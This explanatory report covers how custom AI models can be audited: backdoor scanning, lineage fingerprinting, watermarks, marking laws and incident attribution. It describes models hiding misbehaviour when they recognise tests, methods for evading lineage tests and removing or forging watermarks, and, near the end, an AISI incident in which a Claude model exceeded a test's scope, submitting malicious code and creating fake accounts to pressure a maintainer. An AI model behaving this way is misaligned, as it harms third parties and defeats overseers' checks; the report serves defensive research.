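A model that recognises tests can hide its bad behaviour whenever someone is checking. An attacker could train a model to refuse every request in a well-known safety test, along with any similar request. A model could also behave well when it detects other signs of testing, such as a long series of unrelated questions from the same user. Test questions taken from real conversations would be harder to recognise, but a custom model with few users may not have enough conversations to draw on, or they may be too private to use.

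Comparing weights avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on which questions the tester asks. But an attacker who knows how the comparison works could try to make the changes look normal, and Bulut didn't test this. Egler and colleagues suggest that attackers could also target the auditing agent by adding text to a training dataset that says all the data is harmless. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

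Newer AI models still miss many backdoors, even when they can inspect a suspect model's weights and run it. Bulut cites an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 per cent of the 114 altered models, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 per cent. Of 103 unaltered public models, Opus flagged two. Astra flagged one but gave no verdict on the other 102, so a hub that required a verdict of clean from Astra wouldn't have published any of them.

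## Tracing a model to its ancestors

Some of the best scanning methods compare a custom model with its base model, but the model's hub page may name the wrong base or none. An investigator who finds a fault in one model also needs to know which other models could have inherited it. Both tasks depend on the model's lineage, the chain of models and alterations from which it descends. Without a reliable record of lineage, the investigator can look for a fingerprint, a trait the model already has that helps identify it or its ancestors. A watermark, by contrast, works only if someone added it in advance.

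### Lineage testing as a hypothesis test

The null hypothesis of a lineage test is that two models started from separate random weights and learned independently. The tester measures how similar the two models are, then compares the result with the similarity between control models known to be unrelated. If the two models are much more alike than the controls, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

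The controls are necessary because unrelated models also give some of the same outputs. Almost any language model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so no fixed level of agreement proves descent.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If a pair is more similar than all n controls, the lowest p-value the tester can claim from this ranking is 1/(n + 1). With seven controls that is 1/8, and a p-value of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 controls. The controls also have to be independent of one another, so ten fine-tuned versions of one base model provide little more evidence than one.

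A tester who has the files for both a model and its suspected ancestor can compare their weights directly. Outsiders testing a hosted model can only send it prompts and compare its answers with the suspected ancestor's.

### A test that reads the weights

Thakur and Khoury designed a test for models built from residual blocks, which include most current language models. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. In the simplest case the correction comes from two matrices, W(in) and W(out), with another operation between them. The test ignores that operation and multiplies the matrices:

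M = W(out) × W(in)

If d numbers pass from one block to the next, M has d rows and d columns. Training usually gives M a component that is a multiple of the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models also have this component, so it makes unrelated models look alike. The test removes it:

E = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. For example, if M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), then tr(M) is −4 and d is 2. The test subtracts −2 from each diagonal entry, which leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1).

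The test then treats each model's E as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It matches each block to its closest counterpart and averages the similarities over all the blocks to get the lineage score. When d is 4,096, each list has about 16.8 million numbers. Two random lists of that length typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0002 of zero, so even a low score can be strong evidence of shared ancestry.

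The tester sets the threshold by scoring the reference model against independently trained models with the same design and taking the highest score. Any suspect model that scores higher counts as related.

In Thakur and Khoury's experiment on language models with about 30 million parameters, related models scored an average of 0.999 after quantisation, 0.998 after merging in an adapter, 0.98 after fine-tuning and 0.94 after pruning 30 to 70 per cent of the weights. No related model scored below 0.855, and no unrelated one scored above 0.004. Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 with three known descendants and seven unrelated models of the same design. Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna both scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, and no unrelated model scored above 0.0004.

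The test can also distinguish descent from imitation. Students trained from fresh weights to copy a teacher's outputs scored about 0.002, no higher than other unrelated models. These students agreed with the teacher's choice of next token only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, but better imitators should also score near zero because the test uses only weights.

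Both models must have the same number of blocks and the same d, so the test can't compare a small model with a large one. It also requires both sets of weights, which means outsiders usually can't run it on hosted models.

### Tests that only ask questions

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' replies to prompts. The tester sends random short prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to predict, to the suspect model, its suspected ancestor and several control models, and records only the first token of each reply. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they produce the same first token.

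Suppose the suspect agrees with its suspected ancestor on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar control on 350. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a gap this large in the ancestor's favour would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. The tester repeats this comparison with every control and declares a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the ancestor than with each control.

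On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the real relationships, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it declared were correct. Sending more prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct for badly chosen controls. If the suspect and its supposed ancestor were both trained on a lot of legal text and none of the controls were, the two may appear related however many prompts the tester sends.

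The test also depends on the exact text the models receive. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tried it with base models that received raw text and custom models that mostly received the same text through a chat template. The probability that a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one was 0.461, no better than guessing. When every model received raw text, it was 0.988, slightly better than their own method's 0.965. Someone testing a hosted chatbot usually can't bypass its template.

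Their method, Stemma, looks for shared mistakes in multiple-choice questions. It is named after the family trees that scholars draw for old manuscripts by tracing variants passed from copy to copy. The tester asks the source model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, each with the options in four different orders. The tester keeps questions on which the source consistently chooses the same wrong answer, then discards those on which unrelated models often choose it too. Without that filter, the test would often produce false matches, because unrelated models share many wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues found. The 40 best questions form the fingerprint.

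The suspect model then answers these 40 questions in all four orders, which takes 160 queries. Its score is the share of its answers that match the source model's mistakes. In one example, the source was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version matched the source's answers 32 times, and an unrelated Qwen3 model matched them 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched them 39 times and the Qwen3 model 10 times.

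Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a false-match rate of 1 per cent. It detected 93.5 per cent in another set that included models with different system prompts, sampling settings and added search results. The false-match rate in the main test represents only about seven of 672 unrelated pairs.

A housing charity could put the 160 questions to a letting agency's chatbot, if the chatbot will answer exam questions. But creating the fingerprint requires the source model's probabilities for each answer option. If the suspected source is a closed model, the charity would need help from the model's developer.

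### Models with several ancestors

A custom model can have several ancestors, so the tester may have to check many candidates, and each test adds another chance of error. With a false-match rate of 1 per cent and 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

The Model Provenance Set, developed by Qiu and colleagues, considers all the candidates together. It measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's and picks the closest candidate on average. It then shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt, recalculates the averages and repeats this 1,000 times. If at most 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a candidate that stands out as much as the closest candidate did, the method moves the closest candidate into the set of likely ancestors. It repeats the procedure on the remaining candidates until none stands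 out.

With enough prompts and under certain statistical assumptions, the set should contain every true ancestor at least 95 per cent of the time. When Qiu and colleagues hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 members. The version that compares next tokens needed many more queries than Stemma, and its results levelled off at between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts.

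The guarantee doesn't help if an ancestor is missing from the list of candidates. The experiments also used chains of descent, so they don't establish how well the method works on mergers. Thakur and Khoury tested mergers, but only in very small networks. When they averaged the weights of two unrelated networks, the lineage score rose with the share that came from the reference network. So a low but clearly positive score could mean either a merger or heavy retraining like Code Llama's.

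### Which model came first

A recall also depends on knowing which model descends from which, because models inherit faults from their parents but not from their children. Similarity between two models is symmetric, so it can't show which one is the parent.

Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction from a side effect of fine-tuning, which makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples. Its children inherit most of that increase. For each training task, the tester calculates the average log-probability that each model gives to the correct answers, then subtracts the suspected parent's figure from the suspected child's. If the parent is the right one, only the task used to train the child should show a large increase, and the other differences should be close to zero. The score is

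score = largest difference − the greater of (second-largest difference, size of the most negative difference)

Suppose model A is a base model fine-tuned on mathematics, and model B is model A fine-tuned further on translation. If each round of training raises the average log-probability for its task by 0.6, the scores are as follows.

| Suspected parent and child | Difference on mathematics | Difference on translation | Score |
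|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base and B (skips a generation) | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| B and A (reversed) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

An algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score. In 25 trees of seven or nine models, it identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time when the tester had the actual training examples. When the tester had other examples of the same tasks instead, accuracy fell to 56 per cent. Random guessing would be right about one time in six or eight, depending on the size of the tree.

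These tests were easier than a real investigation would be. The tester knew which model was the root and which tasks the others had learned, every member of the family was present, and none had been made by merging other models. The method also needs the models' output probabilities, which many hosts don't provide. An investigator who has the weights can use an older method, MoTHer, which links models with similar weights and uses the shape of each model's weight distribution to infer which is the parent.

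### Siblings that look alike

Even a good measure of similarity may rank a model's sibling above its parent. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give each model 250 unfinished prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and list the 20 next tokens it ranks highest near its final layer. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the prompts. If two lists share ten tokens, the similarity for that prompt is 10/30, or 0.33.

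The team tested whether this could identify the bases of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for only one of the five models and second for the other four. In two of those four cases, the top candidate was an instruction-tuned version of the true base. In one of these two, the instruction-tuned version had a similarity score of 0.58 and the true base had 0.57. In a third case, the top candidate was another R1-trained model with a different Qwen base.

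When the researchers removed the true bases from the list, the top candidate was still a relative from the same developer in all five cases. An investigator who assumed the parent must be on the list would have named the wrong model every time.

Models can also look related without sharing any weights. Three pairs of models from the Pythia family, trained separately on identical data, had an average similarity of 0.48. Three pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base averaged 0.39, and pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.22. Similar answers are weak evidence that one model inherited another's weights. They can still help an investigation, because a fault that comes from widely used training data may affect both models even if they share no weights.

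### An atlas of models

Pairwise tests become more useful when an investigator can add the results to a map of known relationships. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow is an alteration, such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. A merged model has several arrows leading to it. The graph could also store each model's training data, licence and test results.

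The first version of the atlas shows about 63,000 models from Hugging Face, which then had more than 1.5 million. Fewer than 30 per cent of those named a parent. The newsletter writer manlius points out in an article about the atlas that a missing arrow between two models often means only that nobody declared the relationship.

To fill these gaps, Horwitz and colleagues look for the models with the closest weights, then use other evidence to decide which links are plausible. Upload dates can suggest which model came first, although someone may upload an old model late. They also account for duplicate files, the typical patterns left by quantisation, and series of checkpoints saved during one training run. An algorithm that used only distances between weights could confuse these checkpoints, which form a sequence, with separate experiments on the same base, which are siblings.

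The atlas can also help estimate how an untested model will behave. The Mistral-7B family had about 17,500 models, but only 300 had a recorded score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest tested relatives predicted its own score with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. An investigator could try to trace a fault in a similar way, by testing a few hundred models in a family and then concentrating on the branches where the fault appeared. This would work for inherited faults but not for a mistake that one customer made in their own training data.

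Mergers, distillation, and the ancestry of models available only through a host remain difficult to reconstruct. The atlas doesn't cover private models.

### Searching among a million models

Comparing a faulty model with a million others can easily produce more false matches than real ones, the same problem that arises when monitoring a million models. A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 matches with unrelated models, and Stemma's rate of 1 per cent would produce about 10,000.

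Checking the matches with a different test would remove many of the false matches. If the weights are available, comparing them is a good second test because it shouldn't repeat errors caused by similar training data. Running Stemma on a million suspects would take 160 million queries, or about 440 days at 38 seconds per suspect on one machine. The investigator could divide the work among many machines, or start with the models whose declared ancestry or design makes a match likely.

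Nobody has tested these methods on enough models to establish a false-match rate as low as 1 in 10,000. Nikolić and colleagues used 600 models, about one in 5,000 of those now on Hugging Face. Qiu and colleagues never searched more than 100 candidates at once. Thakur and Khoury compared only seven unrelated models with Llama 2, though these scored so far below its descendants that the true false-match rate may be very low.

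Identifying a model's family is much easier than identifying a specific model within it, because base models are trained separately and at length, while fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna scored 0.995 and 0.996 for similarity to the base model, so both clearly belong to its family, but these scores don't show whether one descends from the other. The average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 declared siblings, any of which might resemble it more than its parent does.

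Exact changes in the weights contain more information. In every tree that Ogawa and colleagues built, connecting the models with the most similar weight changes recovered all the links between parents and children, but didn't show which model in each pair was the parent. The largest tree had only nine models, though. A family with thousands of members might include many that different customers had trained on the same public dataset, and these would be much harder to tell apart.

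If a fault began in a base model, identifying the family may be enough, since every descendant needs checking. If it began in one fine-tuned model, the investigator has to find that model's branch or test the whole family.

### What an evader could change

Most publishers who fail to name a parent probably aren't hiding anything. Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry has several options, and tests that compare models' answers are the easiest to defeat. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both assume that the suspect model's owner hasn't adapted it to avoid detection. An owner could add noise to the answers, block multiple-choice questions or train the model to answer MMLU questions differently. A tester can make this harder by using private questions from several sources.

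Someone can also disguise a model's weights without changing its answers, by reordering the units inside a block and the matching rows and columns of its matrices. In four families of public models, this reordering removed more than 93 per cent of the signal from a simple comparison of weights. It doesn't affect Thakur and Khoury's test, because the reordering cancels out when the test multiplies the two matrices.

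A direct attack on the test adjusts a model's weights to lower its lineage score while preserving its outputs. In an experiment on a small network, reducing the score to the level of an unrelated network increased prediction error by 1.5 per cent, and pushing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12 per cent. The increase for a large language model is unknown. An evader could also train a new model from scratch on the original's answers, or delete a block, since the test doesn't compare models with different numbers of blocks.

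## Watermarks in text and in weights

Ancestry tests rely on traits a model happens to have, and they are better at identifying a family than a single model. A watermark can be more specific because someone chooses the pattern in advance and keeps a record of it. If every custom model put its own hidden pattern into its text, an investigator could tell which model wrote the false repair advice one tenant received, without using the letting agency's chatbot.

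### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic design for watermarking text. Before the model picks each token, software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured tokens. It then raises every favoured token's score by a fixed amount. At a typical setting, this multiplies a favoured token's odds against an unfavoured one by about 7.4. Between two tokens that were equally likely, one favoured and one not, the model now picks the favoured one 88 per cent of the time. A token that had a 99.9 per cent probability keeps at least 99.3 per cent even if it is unfavoured, so the watermark rarely forces in a wrong word where only one fits.

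Anyone with the key can repeat each split and count the favoured tokens, without running the model. If a text has T tokens, g of them are favoured, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is favoured at each step, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Text written without the key should contain about γT favoured tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds γT. For example, if half the vocabulary is favoured, a 200-token text written without the key should contain about 100 favoured tokens. If a text contains 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. A score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts.

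Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on 200-token texts from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The texts contained an average of 159.5 favoured tokens, and 98.4 per cent of them passed a threshold of z = 4. Most of the failures were predictable passages, such as memorised text, where the model had few plausible next tokens.

The formula assumes that each token is separate evidence. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 30 times will look watermarked even if a person wrote it, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once. The formula is also an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it produces more false positives than expected. In the example, the exact chance of 130 or more favoured tokens is about 1 in 75,000 if the software decides independently whether each token is favoured.

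Google uses a different design, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them up. The key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. The software then pairs the winners and compares them using a new set of scores, repeating this until one token is left. The detector recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

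Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50 per cent. Half the time the two candidates in a match are different words, and the winner scores 1 with a probability of 75 per cent. The other half they are the same word, and the probability is 50 per cent. The average is 62.5 per cent. If "grey" had a probability of 99 per cent, the average would be only 50.5 per cent, so this design also leaves little trace in predictable text. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still appears with the probability the model gave it. In a test on about 20 million Gemini responses, users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers didn't differ significantly.

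Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text to watermark Claude's text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), code generally carries less of a watermark than other text, because much of it has to be exact.

### One key for each model

A host with a million custom models could give each one its own key, then test a suspicious text against all of them. For a 200-token text this takes 200 million checks, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes, but testing so many keys produces false matches. If a match requires 130 favoured tokens, one wrong key in 90,000 would match by chance, so a million wrong keys would produce about 11 false matches. An investigator who stopped at the first match would probably accuse the wrong model.

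To bring the chance of even one false match down to about 1 per cent, each test needs a false-match rate of 1 in 100 million. That corresponds to a z of 5.6, or about 140 favoured tokens out of 200. The average text in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment would pass easily. A text with a weaker mark would need to be longer. If f is the share of its tokens that are favoured, and half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, an average text reaches the threshold when

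T = (z / (2f − 1))²

| Share of tokens favoured | Tokens needed for one key | Tokens needed for a million keys |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 87 |
| 60% | 136 | 784 |

Both columns allow a 1 per cent chance of a false match overall. Going from one key to a million multiplies the length needed by about six, but going from a million to a billion increases it by only about another 43 per cent.

Chatbot replies are often short. If a reply has 40 tokens and 32 are favoured, about 90 of a million wrong keys would match at least as well. An investigator who knows that five such replies came from the same chatbot can combine them into a 200-token sample, but a sentence repeated in all five counts only once.

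*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tests a similar scheme, in which each identifier stands for a user or a version of a model. It simulated 1,000 users with 100 texts each, then added identifiers that no text belonged to. The detector never matched a flagged text to the wrong user, but it identified fewer texts as the number of identifiers grew, because the threshold had to rise. *The Stable Signature* (2023) found the same pattern for image generators when each recipient had a separately marked copy of the model. With a strict threshold, then, the main drawback of having many models is that more texts go unidentified.

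### One key with a model number

Instead of a million keys, the host could use one shared key and hide a model number in the text. Twenty binary digits, or bits, are enough to number 1,048,576 models. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) proposes such a watermark, which encodes each bit position independently. In a simple version, the key assigns each token to one of the 20 positions. The software favours one half of the vocabulary if the bit at that position is 1 and the other half if it is 0. The detector reads each bit by majority vote among the tokens at its position, so it needs only one pass through the text.

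The disadvantage is that each bit gets only a twentieth of the evidence. A 200-token text has about ten tokens per bit. If 80 per cent of tokens are favoured, the vote gets each bit right 98 per cent of the time, but it gets all 20 right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). Doubling the text to 400 tokens raises the chance of getting all 20 right to about 97 per cent. With separate keys, all 200 tokens of the shorter text would count as evidence for or against each model, and the right model would pass the 140-token threshold more than 99 per cent of the time.

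A better code can recover some of the loss by making every pair of model numbers differ in many positions. But when 80 per cent of tokens are favoured, the information-theoretic limit is 0.28 bits per token, so a 20-bit model number needs at least 72 tokens. Detecting the watermark at z = 4, without reading the number, takes about 44 tokens.

Errors in reading the number can also implicate the wrong model. With a million models in use, 95 per cent of the 20-bit numbers are assigned, so a single misread bit will usually produce another model's number. With 30-bit numbers, only about one in 1,000 would be assigned, and most errors would produce a number that matches no model. But the ten extra bits require about 50 per cent more text for the same accuracy per bit.

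### Whether the mark survives customisation

Customisation causes few problems for text watermarking when the model runs on a host's servers. The host adds the watermark while choosing tokens, after the model has calculated their probabilities, so fine-tuning can't remove it. The host also knows which adapter it is running and can pick the matching key. Fine-tuning can still weaken the watermark if it makes the answers more predictable, and a customer's settings can weaken it too. For six older Claude models, a temperature other than the default may make the text watermark unreliable, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

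Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that chooses the tokens and can leave the watermark out. The publisher therefore has to build it into the weights. One method, distillation, trains a copy of the model to match the probabilities that the original produces with an ordinary text watermark applied. The copy then produces marked text in any runtime. Another method, GaussMark, adds a small amount of random noise, generated from a key, to some of the weights. To test a text, the detector calculates which changes to those weights would make the text more likely and checks whether they resemble the noise.

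In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such marks survive common alterations. They marked a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, altered it, and had it write 200-token completions of 100 news articles. The table gives the share of texts in which they detected the mark, using a threshold that would also flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts.

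| Alteration | Distilled watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Adapter, 500 steps on general web text | 76% | 86% |
| All weights, 500 steps on general web text | 35% | 48% |
| All weights, 2,500 steps on general web text | 22% | 29% |
| Adapter, 2,500 steps on mathematics | 99% | 96% |

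Quantisation does little harm to the watermark because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same. The good result for the mathematics adapter came from tests on news articles, and detection was much worse on mathematics. This makes the result less reassuring, because a model's incidents are likely to involve the subject it was customised for, which is where the watermark fades fastest.

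More recent work has made marks survive merging but not fine-tuning. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, temporarily merged a Llama 3.1 model with its unmarked original at every training step, then adjusted the weights so that the merged version would still produce marked text. When they made a German and a mathematics version of the model and merged the two in equal parts, they detected the mark in 70 per cent of German texts, compared with 22 per cent when the mark was added by ordinary distillation. These tests used a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

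The merged model was easier to detect than the German version alone. Fine-tuning on German had reduced detection from 99 to 17 per cent on German text, and from 98 to 34 per cent on English. Merging probably helped because it diluted the changes specific to each version and kept the watermark they shared.

Training on more marked text also helps a watermark survive later training. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into a small GPT-2 model using 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of training on mathematics, detection on general text was 91 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the usual method. After 2,500 steps on general web text, the figures were 84 and 73 per cent. Doing this for a large model would be expensive.

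Even a perfectly durable watermark in a base model would identify only the model's family, since every descendant would inherit it. To identify a single custom model, its maker would have to train another watermark into it. Scharff and colleagues' standard distillation took about four hours on four high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is a lot to add when training an adapter that otherwise needs little compute.

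Publishers can also train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. An investigator who knows the phrase could try it on the letting agency's chatbot, but the test would reveal nothing about advice a tenant had already received. Such a mark is technically a harmless backdoor, so a hub's scanner might flag it.

### Removal and forgery

Editing a text weakens its watermark, and the model becomes unidentifiable before the watermark becomes undetectable. Suppose someone replaces every fifth token in a 200-token text that had 160 favoured ones. Each replacement also changes which tokens are favoured at the next position, so about 80 tokens now have an even chance of being favoured. The expected count falls to 0.5 × 80 + 0.8 × 120 = 136. That is still overwhelming evidence when testing a single key, but less than the 140 needed when searching a million keys.

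A watermark is easier to disrupt if its splits depend on more of the preceding text. With SynthID-Text's window of four previous tokens, replacing every fifth token would affect every score. Rewriting the text with another AI model has a similar effect and takes less effort. Someone who has downloaded a marked model can instead remove the mark by fine-tuning the model or merging it with an unmarked one.

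An attacker could forge a watermark to make an innocent model look responsible. The attacker can collect many of the model's answers, work out which words unusually often follow which others, and write text with the same pattern. A longer window makes the pattern harder to learn, which partly offsets the longer window's weakness to editing. The attacker could also write false legal advice in French and ask the target model to translate it. The translation would carry a genuine watermark, because the model chose every word.

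Gloaguen and colleagues don't consider forgery a fundamental problem for downloaded models, because a user can already make the model produce harmful text with a real mark. They also argue that impersonating another user's number isn't an issue because publishers usually release a single fixed model. That assumption fails when there are a million custom versions with different numbers. In these designs, the key that reads a mark can also write one, so anyone who obtained a key shared by all the models could frame any of them. If each model had its own key, a stolen key would endanger only that model. Hosts can reduce the risk by keeping the keys and testing texts for investigators.

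A model can acquire another model's watermark by accident. Distillation works even when the student trains only on the teacher's text, so a customiser who trains a model on a watermarked model's answers may transfer the watermark to it. A detector could then attribute the custom model's text to the model that supplied its training data.

Some incidents leave no text to test for a watermark. If an AI agent deletes a tenant's records or transfers rent to the wrong account, its only output may be a short command in a fixed format. An email it sent could carry a watermark, but for most actions an investigator would need the logs.

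### What marking laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated. Systems released since 2 August 2026 must comply from the day of release, and older ones have had to since 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives both deadlines and the maximum fine, which is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gave them. The Act's broader exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50, so the duty can also apply to a small custom model.

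A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by mid-August. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that the drafters discussed with major providers how watermarks affect very short texts, and set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many chatbot replies are shorter than that. The code's requirement for interoperable watermark detection takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marking and detection as of 2 December.

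None of this requires the mark to identify the model, so a host could comply by putting the same "made by AI" signal into the output of a million custom models. Anthropic's help page lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks, but checking text with Anthropic's key shows only that Claude was probably involved. The mark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. If the letting agency's chatbot ran on Claude, a positive result would narrow the search to Anthropic's models, but it wouldn't show which version wrote the advice or whether the agency's own instructions caused the error.

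California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and later postponed to August 2026, goes further. Where technically feasible, the hidden mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. But the requirement covers only images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users, so a text chatbot for one agency's tenants is exempt on both counts.

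## Finding the cause and the responsible party

Attribution means identifying which model acted, which component caused the failure, and which person or organisation is responsible for it. An investigator can answer one of these questions without answering the others. For example, even if a watermark identified the exact model behind the letting agency's chatbot, investigators still wouldn't know why it gave false advice or who should refund the tenants. The tenants know whom to complain to, but nobody yet knows which part of the chatbot is at fault.

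### Swapping components

The most direct way to find a faulty component is to rerun the incident with something changed. The investigator sends the tenant's question to the complete system many times and counts the false answers. They then remove the adapter, restore the original chat template, clear the stored memory or reword the question, and count again after each change.

Suppose a contractor trained the agency's adapter on both residential and commercial leases. Commercial tenants often have to pay for repairs, so the contractor also wrote a template that starts every conversation with a note that the user is a residential tenant. Later, the company that installed the chatbot replaced this template with a generic one. The failure rates in the table are invented.

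| | Contractor's template | Generic template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without the adapter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Base model with the adapter | 0.1% | 4% |

The fault lies in the combination of an adapter that relies on the note and a template that leaves it out, since nearly every false answer needed both. Removing the adapter cuts the failure rate from 4 to 0.1 per cent, so an investigator who tries only that will blame the adapter for 97.5 per cent of the false answers. One who only restores the template will blame the template for the same share. Both measurements are correct, but the shares add up to 195 per cent because nearly all the false answers are counted twice. Someone who tests each change separately on the base model will find a rate of 0.1 per cent both times and wrongly clear both.

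Real models can behave like this. In the wolf experiment by Nief and colleagues, the adapter's trait almost disappeared under a different system prompt.

Sometimes either of two components is enough to cause a failure. For example, if a false rule is in both a stored note and the examples used to train an adapter, the failure will continue after the investigator removes only the note or only the adapter. The investigator therefore has to add suspect components to a clean system as well as remove them from the faulty one.

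A few reruns aren't enough. At a failure rate of 4 per cent, there is a 44 per cent chance that 20 reruns would all give the right answer. With 200 reruns, the investigator should see about eight false answers, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 3,500. Testing the four combinations in the table would take 800 reruns. Five suspect components would give 32 combinations and require 6,400 reruns, which a computer can still do at low cost if it can also recognise a false answer.

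Normally only the host can remove an adapter from a hosted model, so an outside investigator needs the host's cooperation. A downloaded model is easier to investigate because anyone with the separate files can try every combination without asking. But if someone has merged the adapter into the weights, the investigator has to find the right base model first.

### How AISI replayed an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used reruns to investigate an incident in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. AISI had been testing how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could hack by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that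 AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

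Everyone knew which model had acted and who was running it, but its reason for acting was unclear. In its written reasoning, the model often asserted that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that mistake caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them.

An investigator can't treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable account of what caused an incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that, in simulated copies of the original test, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate, perhaps because the model didn't believe it. But the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers judged its justifications for treating the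 targets as simulated to be invalid.

The rate did vary by model. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so recognising the test may explain some of the improvement. In separate simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

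Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a replay as important evidence. It is easy to dismiss, because the replays were simulations and a model that concluded its targets weren't real happened to be right. But the original incident supports the recommendation, since Mythos 5 used the same kind of reasoning there about real people.

AISI didn't need to know the cause to prevent a repeat. It no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. Without that access, a model has no route to outside targets, whatever it does.

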